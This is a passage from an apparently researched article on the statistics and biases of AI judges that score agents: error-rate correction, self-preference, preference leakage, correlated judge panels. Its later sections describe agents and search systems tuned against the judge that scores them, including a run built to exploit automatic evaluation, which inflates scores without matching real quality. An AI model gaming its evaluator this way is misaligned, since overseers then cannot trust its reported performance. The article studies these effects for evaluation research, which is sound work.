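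Dorner and colleagues present the condition as a case where the judge is weaker than the model it evaluates, which is common when developers test a new model. That reading assumes that judging a task is about as hard as doing it. Judging an agent's work may be easier, since finding a forbidden cancellation in a log takes less skill than handling an angry customer. But the theorem depends on the judge's error rate, and as agents improve, a judge has to make fewer mistakes to keep that rate below the agent's failure rate.

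A judge that often agrees with human labels may not reduce the number of labels needed. If an agent succeeds on 90% of trials and a judge passes 90% of them at random, the judge agrees with the human labels 82% of the time and its raw score is correct on average. But its J is 0 and it saves no labels. It would also keep passing 90% of trials if the agent got worse.

Dorner and colleagues measured how far a judge could reduce the number of labels needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. The reduction stayed below a factor of 2 except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far smaller. It rose somewhat when the judge gave probabilities instead of a pass or fail.

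They also describe ways to exceed this limit. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, the bound for PPI rises from 2 to 4. Specialised judges, or tasks that are much easier to check than to do, could therefore save more labels. Sampling separately from different groups of trials might also help, though in their experiments it rarely gained more than a factor of 2 at the frontier.

With random calibration trials and unlimited judged ones, the variance formulas imply that the Rogan-Gladen estimate is more precise than the share of labelled trials that humans passed only when ρ² is above one half. An evaluator whose judge meets the theorem's condition should therefore never expect this gain in precision.

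### A judge that correction can't rescue

In the tau2-bench study, humans would pass about 57% of the trials. The main judge has a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.08, so its J is only about 0.04.

The judge's raw pass rate was 95%. Correcting it with the measured error rates in the Rogan-Gladen formula gives 57%. This matches the pass rate in the human labels, but the match doesn't validate the correction, because the error rates were calculated from those same labels. If the judge's raw pass rate had been one percentage point lower, the corrected estimate would have been about 34%. If the 120 labelled trials are treated as a simple random sample, the 95% interval is roughly ±90 percentage points, which covers every possible pass rate. The labels are also consistent with J, the formula's denominator, being zero.

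The other evaluators in the study were more informative. The last column of this table, calculated from Im's figures, gives the number of labels PPI++ would need to be as precise as 100 labels alone, again assuming unlimited judged trials.

| Evaluator of task handling | J | Labels needed instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.04 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 0.13 | 92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0.26 | 87 |
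| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 | 78 |
| One-bit check | 0.47 | 70 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0.64 | 60 |

With only 120 labelled trials, these values are uncertain, and small differences between them mean little. By these estimates, the main judge would save about one label in a hundred, and GPT-5.6 Sol about one in five. A stronger judge helps, but the company would still have to label most of the trials.

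The formulas can also make use of GPT-5.6 Sol's strict verdicts. With the policy, its raw pass rate was only 15%, too low by as much as GPT-4.1 mini's was too high. That score would be badly misleading if published uncorrected, but GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts contain more information than GPT-4.1 mini's. A correction can remove a consistent bias as long as the judge treats good and bad trials differently.

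### Comparing two agents

Evaluators often care less about an agent's pass rate than about whether it beats another agent. If the judge has the same error rates on both agents, the specificity in the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen formula cancels out, and the corrected gap between their pass rates is the raw gap divided by J. A single calibration set is then enough, and it could serve for any number of later agents.

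When the judge errs differently on the two agents, dividing by J widens any false gap this creates. The two agents in the earlier example both succeed half the time, but their raw pass rates are 55% and 65% because the judge wrongly passes more of the second agent's failures. Correcting both rates with the judge's overall sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7 gives 42% and 58%, which widens the false gap from 10 points to 17. With a separate specificity for each agent, 0.8 for the first and 0.6 for the second, the formula gives 50% for both.

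Differences like this can arise simply because one agent is better. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and uses its own answers to grade two models. Both models get the same 80 right, plus 5 more for one and 15 more for the other. The judge marks each extra correct answer as wrong and each shared mistake as right, so the weaker model scores 95 and the stronger one 85. The judge's sensitivity is 94% for the weaker model and 84% for the stronger one. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge always reverses the ranking in this situation. Real models miss some questions the judge gets right. When Llama 3 70B's answers served as the answer key for MMLU, the ranking of the top ten models changed considerably but did not reverse.

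### A correction that made the comparison worse

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested shared calibration on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions and explained their reasoning. A judge read the reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The exam's answer key supplied the true verdicts, so Fiedler could check every estimate against the real gap.

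Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. For the shared correction, all the calibration labels were for Qwen's answers. This mimics a company that has labelled its current model's answers and wants to assess a challenger without paying for more labels. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, divided between Qwen's and Gemma's answers. The table shows the biology results with Mistral Large as the judge. A positive gap means Gemma did better.

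| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +0.048 | |
| Raw judge scores | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

The raw scores ranked the wrong model first, and the shared correction more than doubled the false gap. The interval for the corrected gap excluded zero by a wide margin, so the evaluator could not have spotted the error from the result alone. The judge had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct work but only 75% of Gemma's. Much of Gemma's low pass rate came from the judge rejecting good answers, but the shared correction counted it as evidence of bad ones.

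Fiedler gives a formula for the resulting error. If the judge's sensitivity for the new model differs from the calibrated value by Δq1 and its specificity by Δq0, the corrected pass rate is off by

[ θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0 ] / J

where θ is the new model's true pass rate and J comes from the calibration set. For Gemma this predicts an error of about −0.46. The actual error was −0.52, since the corrected estimate was 24% and the true rate 77%.

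Separate calibration removed the confident mistake, but the Rogan-Gladen interval became too wide to be useful, even with twice as many labels. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. PPI++ gave the right winner but overestimated the gap by a factor of three, and its interval missed the true value. One likely reason is chance in how the questions were split. With such a weak judge, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled answers, so if Gemma happened to do better on the calibration questions than on the test questions, the judge's scores couldn't correct for the difference.

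A judge's errors can also be unequal because it is related to one of the models it scores, but that doesn't explain this result. Fiedler's other judge, Gemma 4 31B, came from the same family as Gemma 3, yet it also accepted only 75% of Gemma 3's correct work, compared with 98% of Qwen's.

The results in other subjects were less dramatic but still show problems. In mathematics, the two models were practically equal, with a true gap of +0.003. The shared correction with Mistral Large estimated the gap at −0.089, with an interval that again excluded zero, while PPI++ estimated it at −0.009. In law, the same judge's raw scores gave a gap of +0.025, almost exactly the true +0.026. But the gap was accurate only because the scores overstated both models' pass rates by nearly the same amount, putting them near 70% when the true rates were just over 30%.

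The experiment shows that a shared correction can reverse a comparison on real data, and the formula behind the reversal applies to any pass-or-fail judge. But the experiment tested small models on exam questions, with a judge that saw their reasoning without the answer, so it can't show how often the reversal would happen with agents that use tools.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check would have exposed the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the difference of −0.12 was within the range of chance. Even if J is the same for two agents, applying one agent's rates to the other can give a wrong correction. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on one agent, and 0.7 and 0.9 on another. J is 0.6 for both, but correcting the first agent's score with the second agent's rates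 gives a pass rate of 83% when the true rate is 50%. An evaluator should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

Using PPI++ with shared calibration doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler proves that if PPI++ estimates one model's pass rate from another model's labels, and the judge's error rates are the same for both, only λ = 1/J gives the right answer on average. With that value, PPI++ becomes the Rogan-Gladen estimate. The advantage of PPI++ comes entirely from having labels for the agent being evaluated.

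Comparing two agents takes many human labels when each agent's trials are labeled separately. If both agents succeed on about half of their trials, and each has 200 labels and 1,000 judged trials, PPI++ estimates the gap between their success rates to within about ±0.08. Reaching ±0.05 takes about 480 labels per agent, even with unlimited judged trials. These figures assume that every trial is independent. Giving both agents the same tasks can narrow the interval, because a hard task lowers both scores and so has less effect on the gap. Repeating trials of the same task usually widens the interval, because those trials tend to succeed or fail together.

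The bootstrap accounts for both effects. It recalculates the estimate thousands of times on random redraws of the data and takes the interval from the spread of the results. For agents, each redraw should select whole tasks and include every trial of both agents on them. Im resampled tasks to compute intervals because each task in that study had 24 trials.

### When calibration and test data differ

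Lee and colleagues recommend a different method from Chen and colleagues because the two groups make different assumptions about the calibration set. Chen and colleagues assume that it is a random sample of the data being measured, in which case PPI++ is more precise. Lee and colleagues expect companies to label one set of trials and reuse it for months while the agent's true pass rate changes. They show that PPI then becomes biased, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate remains correct on average as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

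Suppose that in January an agent passes 70% of its trials, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The company labels a large set of January's trials and uses those labels to correct the judge's scores in June. In one scenario, the agent's pass rate has fallen to 50% by June and the judge's error rates are unchanged. In another, the pass rate is still 70%, but the agent's failures have become harder to spot and the judge's specificity has dropped to 0.5.

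| Estimate for June | Pass rate changed (truth: 0.50) | Specificity changed (truth: 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Plain PPI | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.52) | 0.64 | 0.73 |

When only the pass rate changes, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is exactly right and PPI++ is worse than the raw score, because it relies on January's human labels. When only the specificity changes, PPI++ comes closest and the Rogan-Gladen estimate is furthest off. Lee and colleagues are right about the change they study, but their result doesn't show that their estimate is robust to changes in general. They acknowledge that features such as an answer's length or style could alter the judge's error rates.

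For agents, the error rates may change even if the judge treats each kind of trial as before, because the mix of failures can change. Suppose a judge catches 90% of missing refunds but only 10% of forbidden cancellations. If the two failures are equally common, its specificity is 50%. If forbidden cancellations grow to three quarters of all failures, its specificity falls to 30%. A new version of an agent or a busy holiday season could easily change the mix that much.

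*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image benchmarks, shows that correcting AI judges' verdicts with error rates measured on other data can give misleading results. Two AI judges looked for wrong labels in part of the ImageNet-Hard collection. Correcting their verdicts with their error rates on other sets of images put the share of wrong labels anywhere from 42% to 87%. The estimate was 48% when the same verdicts were corrected with error rates measured against human labels.

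The safest approach is to label a fresh random sample of the trials being measured and use PPI++. The calibration and test data then come from the same source, which settles the dispute. If the evaluator can't get fresh labels, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is reasonable when there is good reason to think that only the pass rate has changed. Confirming that also requires some new labels, so reusing an old calibration set saves less labeling than it appears to.

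An evaluator can also measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of trial, correct each group's score and average the corrected scores, weighted by each group's current share of trials. Lee and colleagues suggest this for features such as length, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of it in a method that estimates the pass rate and the judge's error rates together. Correcting by group handles a changing mix of requests well but leaves few labels for each group. If 200 calibration trials were divided evenly among ten kinds of request, and half were failures, each group's specificity would be estimated from about 10 trials, so a measured value of 0.7 would have a margin of error of nearly 0.3.

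## Judges related to the agent they score

A judge's error rates can differ between two agents because the judge is related to one of them. Self-preference means a judge scores its own output, or output from its model family, higher than the quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a strong model's work may be better and deserve the higher score.

Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 8.5 out of 10 and a rival's answers 7.5, while human graders give them 7.5 and 7.0. The human graders also rate the judge's answers higher, by half a point, so only half of the judge's 1-point gap is bias. Comparing the judge's scores with the human ones gives the same result. The judge scores its own answers 1 point higher than people do, but it also scores the rival's half a point higher, so general leniency explains half of that point and bias towards its own answers explains the rest.

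### Separating bias from quality

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, turn this comparison into a regression, which fits one equation to thousands of scores at once:

judge's score = α + δ + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + η + error

The constant α is the same for every judge, and δ is the judge's general leniency. The slope β shows how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it. The term η adjusts for the quality being rated, such as helpfulness or conciseness. The coefficient γ is then the judge's self-preference, and λ is its preference for other models in its family. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.40 and its own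 0.65.

Nine models answered 596 prompts and then judged all 5,364 answers, and three trained people rated each answer on six qualities. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from related models. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, while Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the strongest models, but about as large as the difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

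The results held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for answer length, and when they replaced the human scores with scores from judges in an unrelated family. Errors in the human scores are a bigger concern because they make the estimate of β too small. If the judge's own answers really are better, the estimate of self-preference then includes some of that difference in quality. The regression also assumes that people and judges have the same taste in things like style.

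Testing judges on questions with known answers avoids relying on noisy human scores. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified because the answers were correct. Unjustified preference remained mainly on questions the judge had answered badly.

A judge that can't solve a problem may accept a wrong answer from any model, including itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks another model's. On one set of maths problems, this comparison reduced the apparent self-preference of Qwen 2.5 32B from 46.6% to 8.3%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 16.2% to −7.3%. Across the paper's tests, only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant.

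### Capable judges and small family effects

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models could recognise their own text, and that those better at recognising it also preferred it more strongly. Spiliopoulou and colleagues object that the study compared a judge's scores for its own and other models' work without holding quality fixed.

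Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether more capable models are fairer judges. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday prompts, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model picked the same answer both times.

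To measure each model's bias, the researchers took how often it picked its own answer and subtracted a baseline, which was how often it consistently picked a designated answer when other models had written both. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral.

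Most of the capable judges were still biased. Thirteen models could pick the better answer at least 80% of the time when the answers differed a lot in quality. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points, and three fell in between.

The size of these biases is uncertain for two reasons. First, the baseline mostly measures how decisive a judge is, because either of the other models' answers could be the designated one. It doesn't remove the effect of the judge's style preferences, although Yang and colleagues say it does. A judge that rates bullet points highly and also writes them will still appear to favour itself. Second, the standard of quality came from two AI judges, GPT-5 and Gemini. If they overrate a model's answers, that model may look biased against itself when it is only judging them more accurately. Three human experts checked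 a set of deliberately close cases, and their groupings matched the automatic ones for 79.8% of pairs.

*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, November 2026) reported a much weaker effect. Models trained to have different characters scored the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from models that shared their character or family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found small family effects. Gemma and Llama judges gave smaller models from their own families win rates 3.8 and 2.6 points higher than the other judges did, while a Qwen judge gave a model from its own family a win rate 2.8 points lower.

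Differences in method explain some of the apparent contradiction between these results. Yang and colleagues used forced choices between nearly equal answers, which magnify a slight preference. A judge that adds 0.1 points to its own work barely changes an average score out of 10, but it will choose its own answer every time the two are otherwise tied. They also tested models on their own answers, whereas the judges and models in the family comparisons are less closely related. Averages can hide the effect too. The 20 biases in Yang's study average less than +2 points because the positive and negative ones nearly cancel out. An evaluator therefore has to measure the bias of the particular judge being used.

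### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model from another family that learned from the judge's output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, define this problem using three models. A data generator G writes training examples, a student S learns from them, and a judge J scores the student's answers. Preference leakage occurs when

E[J's score for S, where G and J are related] > E[J′'s score for S, where G and J′ are unrelated]

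Here E is the average over prompts and answers, and J′ is an unrelated judge that is equally good at assessing quality. The generator and judge count as related if they are the same model, if one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its output, or if they belong to the same family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues then trained separate student copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from the base versions, which had not yet learned to follow instructions from other models' data. The three models that wrote the training answers then judged the students' answers in pairs on two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

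The leakage score measures the percentage by which a student's win rate under its related judge exceeds its average win rate under both judges, averaged over the two students. Suppose the GPT-trained student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does. Its average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that. The same calculation for the Gemini-trained student also gives 20%, so the leakage score is 20%.

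With Mistral as the student, the leakage score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. With Qwen as the student, the scores for the same pairs were 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. Every large score came from a pair that included Gemini, so the experiment doesn't show that leakage occurs with every pair of generators. The score can't show which judge in a pair is biased. If GPT-4o rated the two students equally and Gemini gave its own student 70% of the wins, the score would still be about 21%.

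Li and colleagues then varied the relationship, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

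The bias was almost as strong after an extra generation of training but much weaker within a family. The result in the last row may partly reflect weaker judges, since they were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

The researchers also mixed the generators' answers with text from people or other models, varying the generators' share of the training data from 10% to 70%. Leakage rose with that share and did not disappear below any threshold. When the student instead learned from the generators' choices between existing answers, the score was 5.2%. This suggests that students pick up the bias mostly by imitating the generator's text.

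Evidence of preference leakage on real leaderboards is limited. Three Vicuna models trained on GPT output ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. Many other differences between the two leaderboards could explain a shift that small. Preference leakage is also hard to rule out for commercial agents, because developers rarely disclose which models wrote their training data.

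### Judges from another family

The usual remedy is to choose a judge from a different model family. Dietz and colleagues suggest using one family only for evaluation. This prevents a judge from scoring its own answers, but they warn that the bias may persist because different families learn from overlapping data. A company that reserves Claude for judging could still be testing an agent trained on Claude's output.

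Models from different families also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard with more answer options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

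A judge that grades by its own answers marks an agent's mistakes as correct when it shares them. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes a similar "affinity bias" in nine judges, which gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Using a judge from another model family is therefore sensible, but it doesn't establish that the judge is independent.

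### Hiding who wrote the answer

Evaluators can remove model names from what the judge sees, but the judge may still recognise a model by its style. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) made small changes to answers, such as replacing words, and judges then favoured their own wrong answers less. But when the researchers went further and neutralised the differences in style, self-preference returned. They explain that a judge can still tell answers apart by the opinions in them.

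A judge may favour its students' answers without recognising them. In Li and colleagues' tests, judges did no better than about chance at identifying text from their own students. The answers did contain traces of the model that wrote them, since a small classifier trained for the task could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, but in a separate test against human preferences, paraphrasing slightly increased GPT-4's bias towards its students.

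In that test, the best remedy was to estimate the bias on a separate set of examples and subtract it, which reduced the measured bias from 17.8 to 7.3. Asking the judge to reason first reduced it only to 15.6. Yang and colleagues had the judge choose separately on accuracy, depth and three other qualities, then took the majority choice. This lowered self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, though most of the improvement came from one of them. For agents, evaluators should hide names because doing so has little downside, but paraphrasing a tool call could change the evidence.

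### Panels of judges

A panel takes the average score or majority verdict of several judges, which reduces the effect of any one judge's bias. If one of three judges adds 0.75 points to a related agent's score, the panel's average rises by 0.25. But a panel can't remove errors that its members share.

If each judge is right on 80% of trials and the judges err independently, a majority of three is right on 90% and a majority of nine on 98%. Now suppose that half of each judge's errors fall on the same 10% of trials, perhaps because a polite ending misleads all of them, and that the rest are independent.

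| Number of judges | Correct if errors are independent | Correct if half of each judge's errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 9 | 98% | 90% |

However many judges join the second panel, it can't exceed 90%, because every judge is wrong on the same tenth of the trials. The correlation between any two judges' errors in this example is 0.44. Survey statisticians have a formula, named after Leslie Kish, that converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

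effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, the result is about 2. As the panel grows, the result approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.3 at that correlation.

Judges on a real panel can be largely redundant. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

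The best single judge scored 71.8% on those questions and beat the panel on three other datasets. A panel can still be useful when there are no labels to identify the best judge. The nine judges averaged about 67.5%, so the panel was better than a judge picked at random. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

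Evidence is divided on whether mixing model families helps. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated almost as strongly across families (0.39) as within them (0.44), and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked product labels for online shops, found a larger difference, with 0.34 across families and 0.53 within them. Its panel of 21 model and prompt combinations carried only as much information as about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed every individual judge. An evaluator with a calibration set can calculate how strongly its judges' errors correlate before paying for more judges.

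### Evidence from agents

Most of these experiments used single answers. In 2025, *Beyond the Surface*, another study of self-preference, still listed agent tasks as a subject for further research. Since then, several studies have looked for self-preference in agents' work.

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had four models judge agents on simulated customer service complaints. Each gave its largest advantage to agents from its own family, although GPT-5's was much smaller than those of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. *GAUGE* (2026), which also tests agents in conversations with simulated users, compared judges from Anthropic and OpenAI. On a seven-point scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scored agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the difference was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for others. Like the leakage score, this comparison can't show whether Claude scored Claude agents too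 high or GPT-5.5 scored them too low. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.92), so the bias matters most when agents have similar scores or must reach a fixed score.

When Verma and colleagues compared judges' scores for planned tool calls with those from a code check, GPT-5.4 showed no general self-preference. On a scale from 0 to 1, it overrated its own plans by 0.012, while its errors on other models' plans ranged from −0.024 to +0.034. The exception was the order of the calls, where it overrated its own plans by 0.172 and other models' plans by at most 0.008. Some of this difference could arise because the code check is strict about order.

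These studies show that family bias can occur when judges score agents' conversations, but not that it occurs with every judge or task. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) goes further and treats evaluation as structurally biased whenever one model both does the work and grades it. That is a good reason not to let an agent certify its own progress, but the bias needn't favour the agent, since nine models in Yang's study favoured others.

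The evidence for preference leakage and redundant panels is even weaker for agents. Li and colleagues tested student models on single answers, and Kohli tested judges on short classification and preference questions. The closest result for panels is Verma's, in which six judges together did no better on tool-call plans than the best single judge. A long transcript might reduce leakage by giving the judge more facts to check, or increase it by containing more text in a familiar style. An evaluator can test for leakage with a particular agent by running a related and an unrelated judge on the same stored trials from that agent and from an unrelated one. Human labels then allow the evaluator to compare each judge's sensitivity and specificity on the two agents.

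## Agents built or tuned with the judge that scores them

A judge can lose its independence, even when its model is unrelated to the agent's, if developers use its verdicts to improve the agent. They may have the agent write several drafts and submit the one the judge rates highest, or train it only on transcripts that the judge passed. They may also rewrite the agent's prompt until the judge's scores rise, or use the scores as the reward in training. These methods can make the agent better, but they also select for the judge's mistakes, because they keep work that the judge wrongly passed.

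The earlier judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, gives a pass rate of 60% to an agent that succeeds on half its attempts. Suppose the developer builds this judge into the agent, which then retries each task until the judge passes an attempt. Out of every 100 attempts, the judge passes 45 good ones and 15 bad ones, so if all tasks are equally hard, 75% of the submitted work is good, up from 50%. But if an evaluator then scores the agent with the same judge, and the judge repeats its verdicts, the pass rate is 100%. The judge can't detect any of the remaining failures, so its specificity for this agent has dropped from 0.7 to 0, and Youden's J from 0.6 to 0. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its attempts would reach 92% by the same method and would also score 100%, so the judge could no longer tell the two agents apart.

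Filtering trials with a weak judge produces almost no real gain but still inflates the score. GPT-4.1 mini, the main judge in Im's tau2-bench study, had a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.08. Keeping only the trials it passed would raise the share of good ones from 57% to about 58%, but the judge would pass all of the remaining trials.

### The UMBRELA study and Kendall's tau

The best measurements of this effect come from search engines. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI judge on 77 runs that 19 teams submitted to TREC. Each run listed up to 100 passages for each of 301 queries, from a collection of about 113 million passages. The judge, UMBRELA, is an open-source reproduction of a method that Microsoft uses for Bing. It used GPT-4o to grade each passage from 0 (unrelated to the query)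 to 3 (dedicated to answering it). Human assessors graded the passages for 27 of the queries entirely by hand. The queries came from recent Bing logs, so GPT-4o's training data was unlikely to include grades for them.

Both sets of grades produce a ranking of the runs, and Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

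Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Five systems form 10 pairs, so two rankings that agree on 8 pairs and disagree on 2 have a tau of 0.6. If there are no ties, the share of pairs on which the rankings disagree is (1 − tau)/2.

The human and AI rankings had a tau of 0.89, so they ordered about one pair of systems in 18 differently. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's judgements "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring how well whole systems perform. They also found that UMBRELA was more lenient than people. Across the 27 queries, with about 330 passages per query, people gave a grade of 0 to an average of 172 passages and UMBRELA to 108. Leniency doesn't change a ranking if it benefits all systems equally.

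### Re-ranking every system with the judge

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, object that weak systems had inflated the tau of 0.89, because any judge can tell a very bad search engine from a good one. Without the bottom 15 of 75 systems, tau was 0.84. Among the top 20 it was 0.51, so the judge and the assessors disagreed about which system was better in about a quarter of the pairs. A researcher who claims to have beaten the best existing systems needs the judge to rank these top systems correctly.

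They had also entered two runs that used AI judges as part of the search engine. For the first, they pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had it compare the best ones in pairs. They designed this run to exploit automatic evaluation, and it came fifth by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by the human ones. Its prompt was different from UMBRELA's, so a developer can benefit from a judge's errors without having a copy of the judge. For the second run, they used an AI judge to re-rank the results of the organisers' baseline, which moved it from 9th to 4th in the human ranking and from 7th to 3rd in UMBRELA's.

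Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone did this. They sorted the passages in every submitted run by UMBRELA's grades, keeping the original order for ties. Search quality, measured by the human grades, improved consistently. But the ranking of systems by UMBRELA's grades now agreed much less with the ranking by human grades.

| Systems compared | Tau before re-ranking | Tau after re-ranking |
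|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

The strongest evidence in the table is the top row, where the share of pairs in the opposite order rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top 20 and top 15, tau fell by only 0.07, because agreement was already poor. The last two rows have no earlier figure, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement the re-ranking caused. A tau of −0.40 among five systems means the rankings disagreed on 7 of 10 pairs. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on at least 7 pairs about a quarter of the time. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the differences between the original systems could be noise, since people judged only 27 queries and the original study gave no error bars.

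The researchers scored the systems with NDCG, a measure that is highest when the most relevant passages come first and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. After re-ranking, twelve systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human grades. Someone who saw only UMBRELA's scores would think that search was nearly solved. Re-ranking can't lift every system to 1, because it only reorders passages that the system has already found. After re-ranking, UMBRELA's score mostly measures how many of its highly graded passages a system retrieved.

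This case is extreme because the systems were scored with the same grades they had used, but it shows how the two findings fit together. Dietz and colleagues, in a later paper with other researchers including Nick Craswell, a co-author of the UMBRELA study, accept that the judge is valid for systems that don't contain an AI judge. They even encourage developers to re-rank with it, since people prefer the results. They object only to scoring the improved systems with the same judge or a closely related one. On this view, the tau of 0.89 is accurate for the systems of 2024, few of which contained a judge, but is little evidence of how well the judge would score their successors.

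### Crucible and the value of evaluation secrets

Re-ranking gives a system all of the judge's grades at once. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a developer gains from knowing only part of an evaluation. They used 19 requests from TREC 2024, each for a report with citations, based on ten million Chinese, Russian and Farsi documents. For each request, human assessors had written 10 to 20 questions and their correct answers without AI help. These are the facts a good report must contain, which search researchers call nuggets. An AI judge, AutoARGUE, checks whether each sentence of a report contains one of these facts and whether the cited document supports the sentence.

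The team built a system called Crucible that works much like the judge. It writes its own list of questions about the topic, retrieves documents, extracts sentences that answer the questions, and assembles the best sentences into a report. The team gave Crucible increasing amounts of inside knowledge.

| What the developer knows | How Crucible uses it | Effect on the judge's scores |
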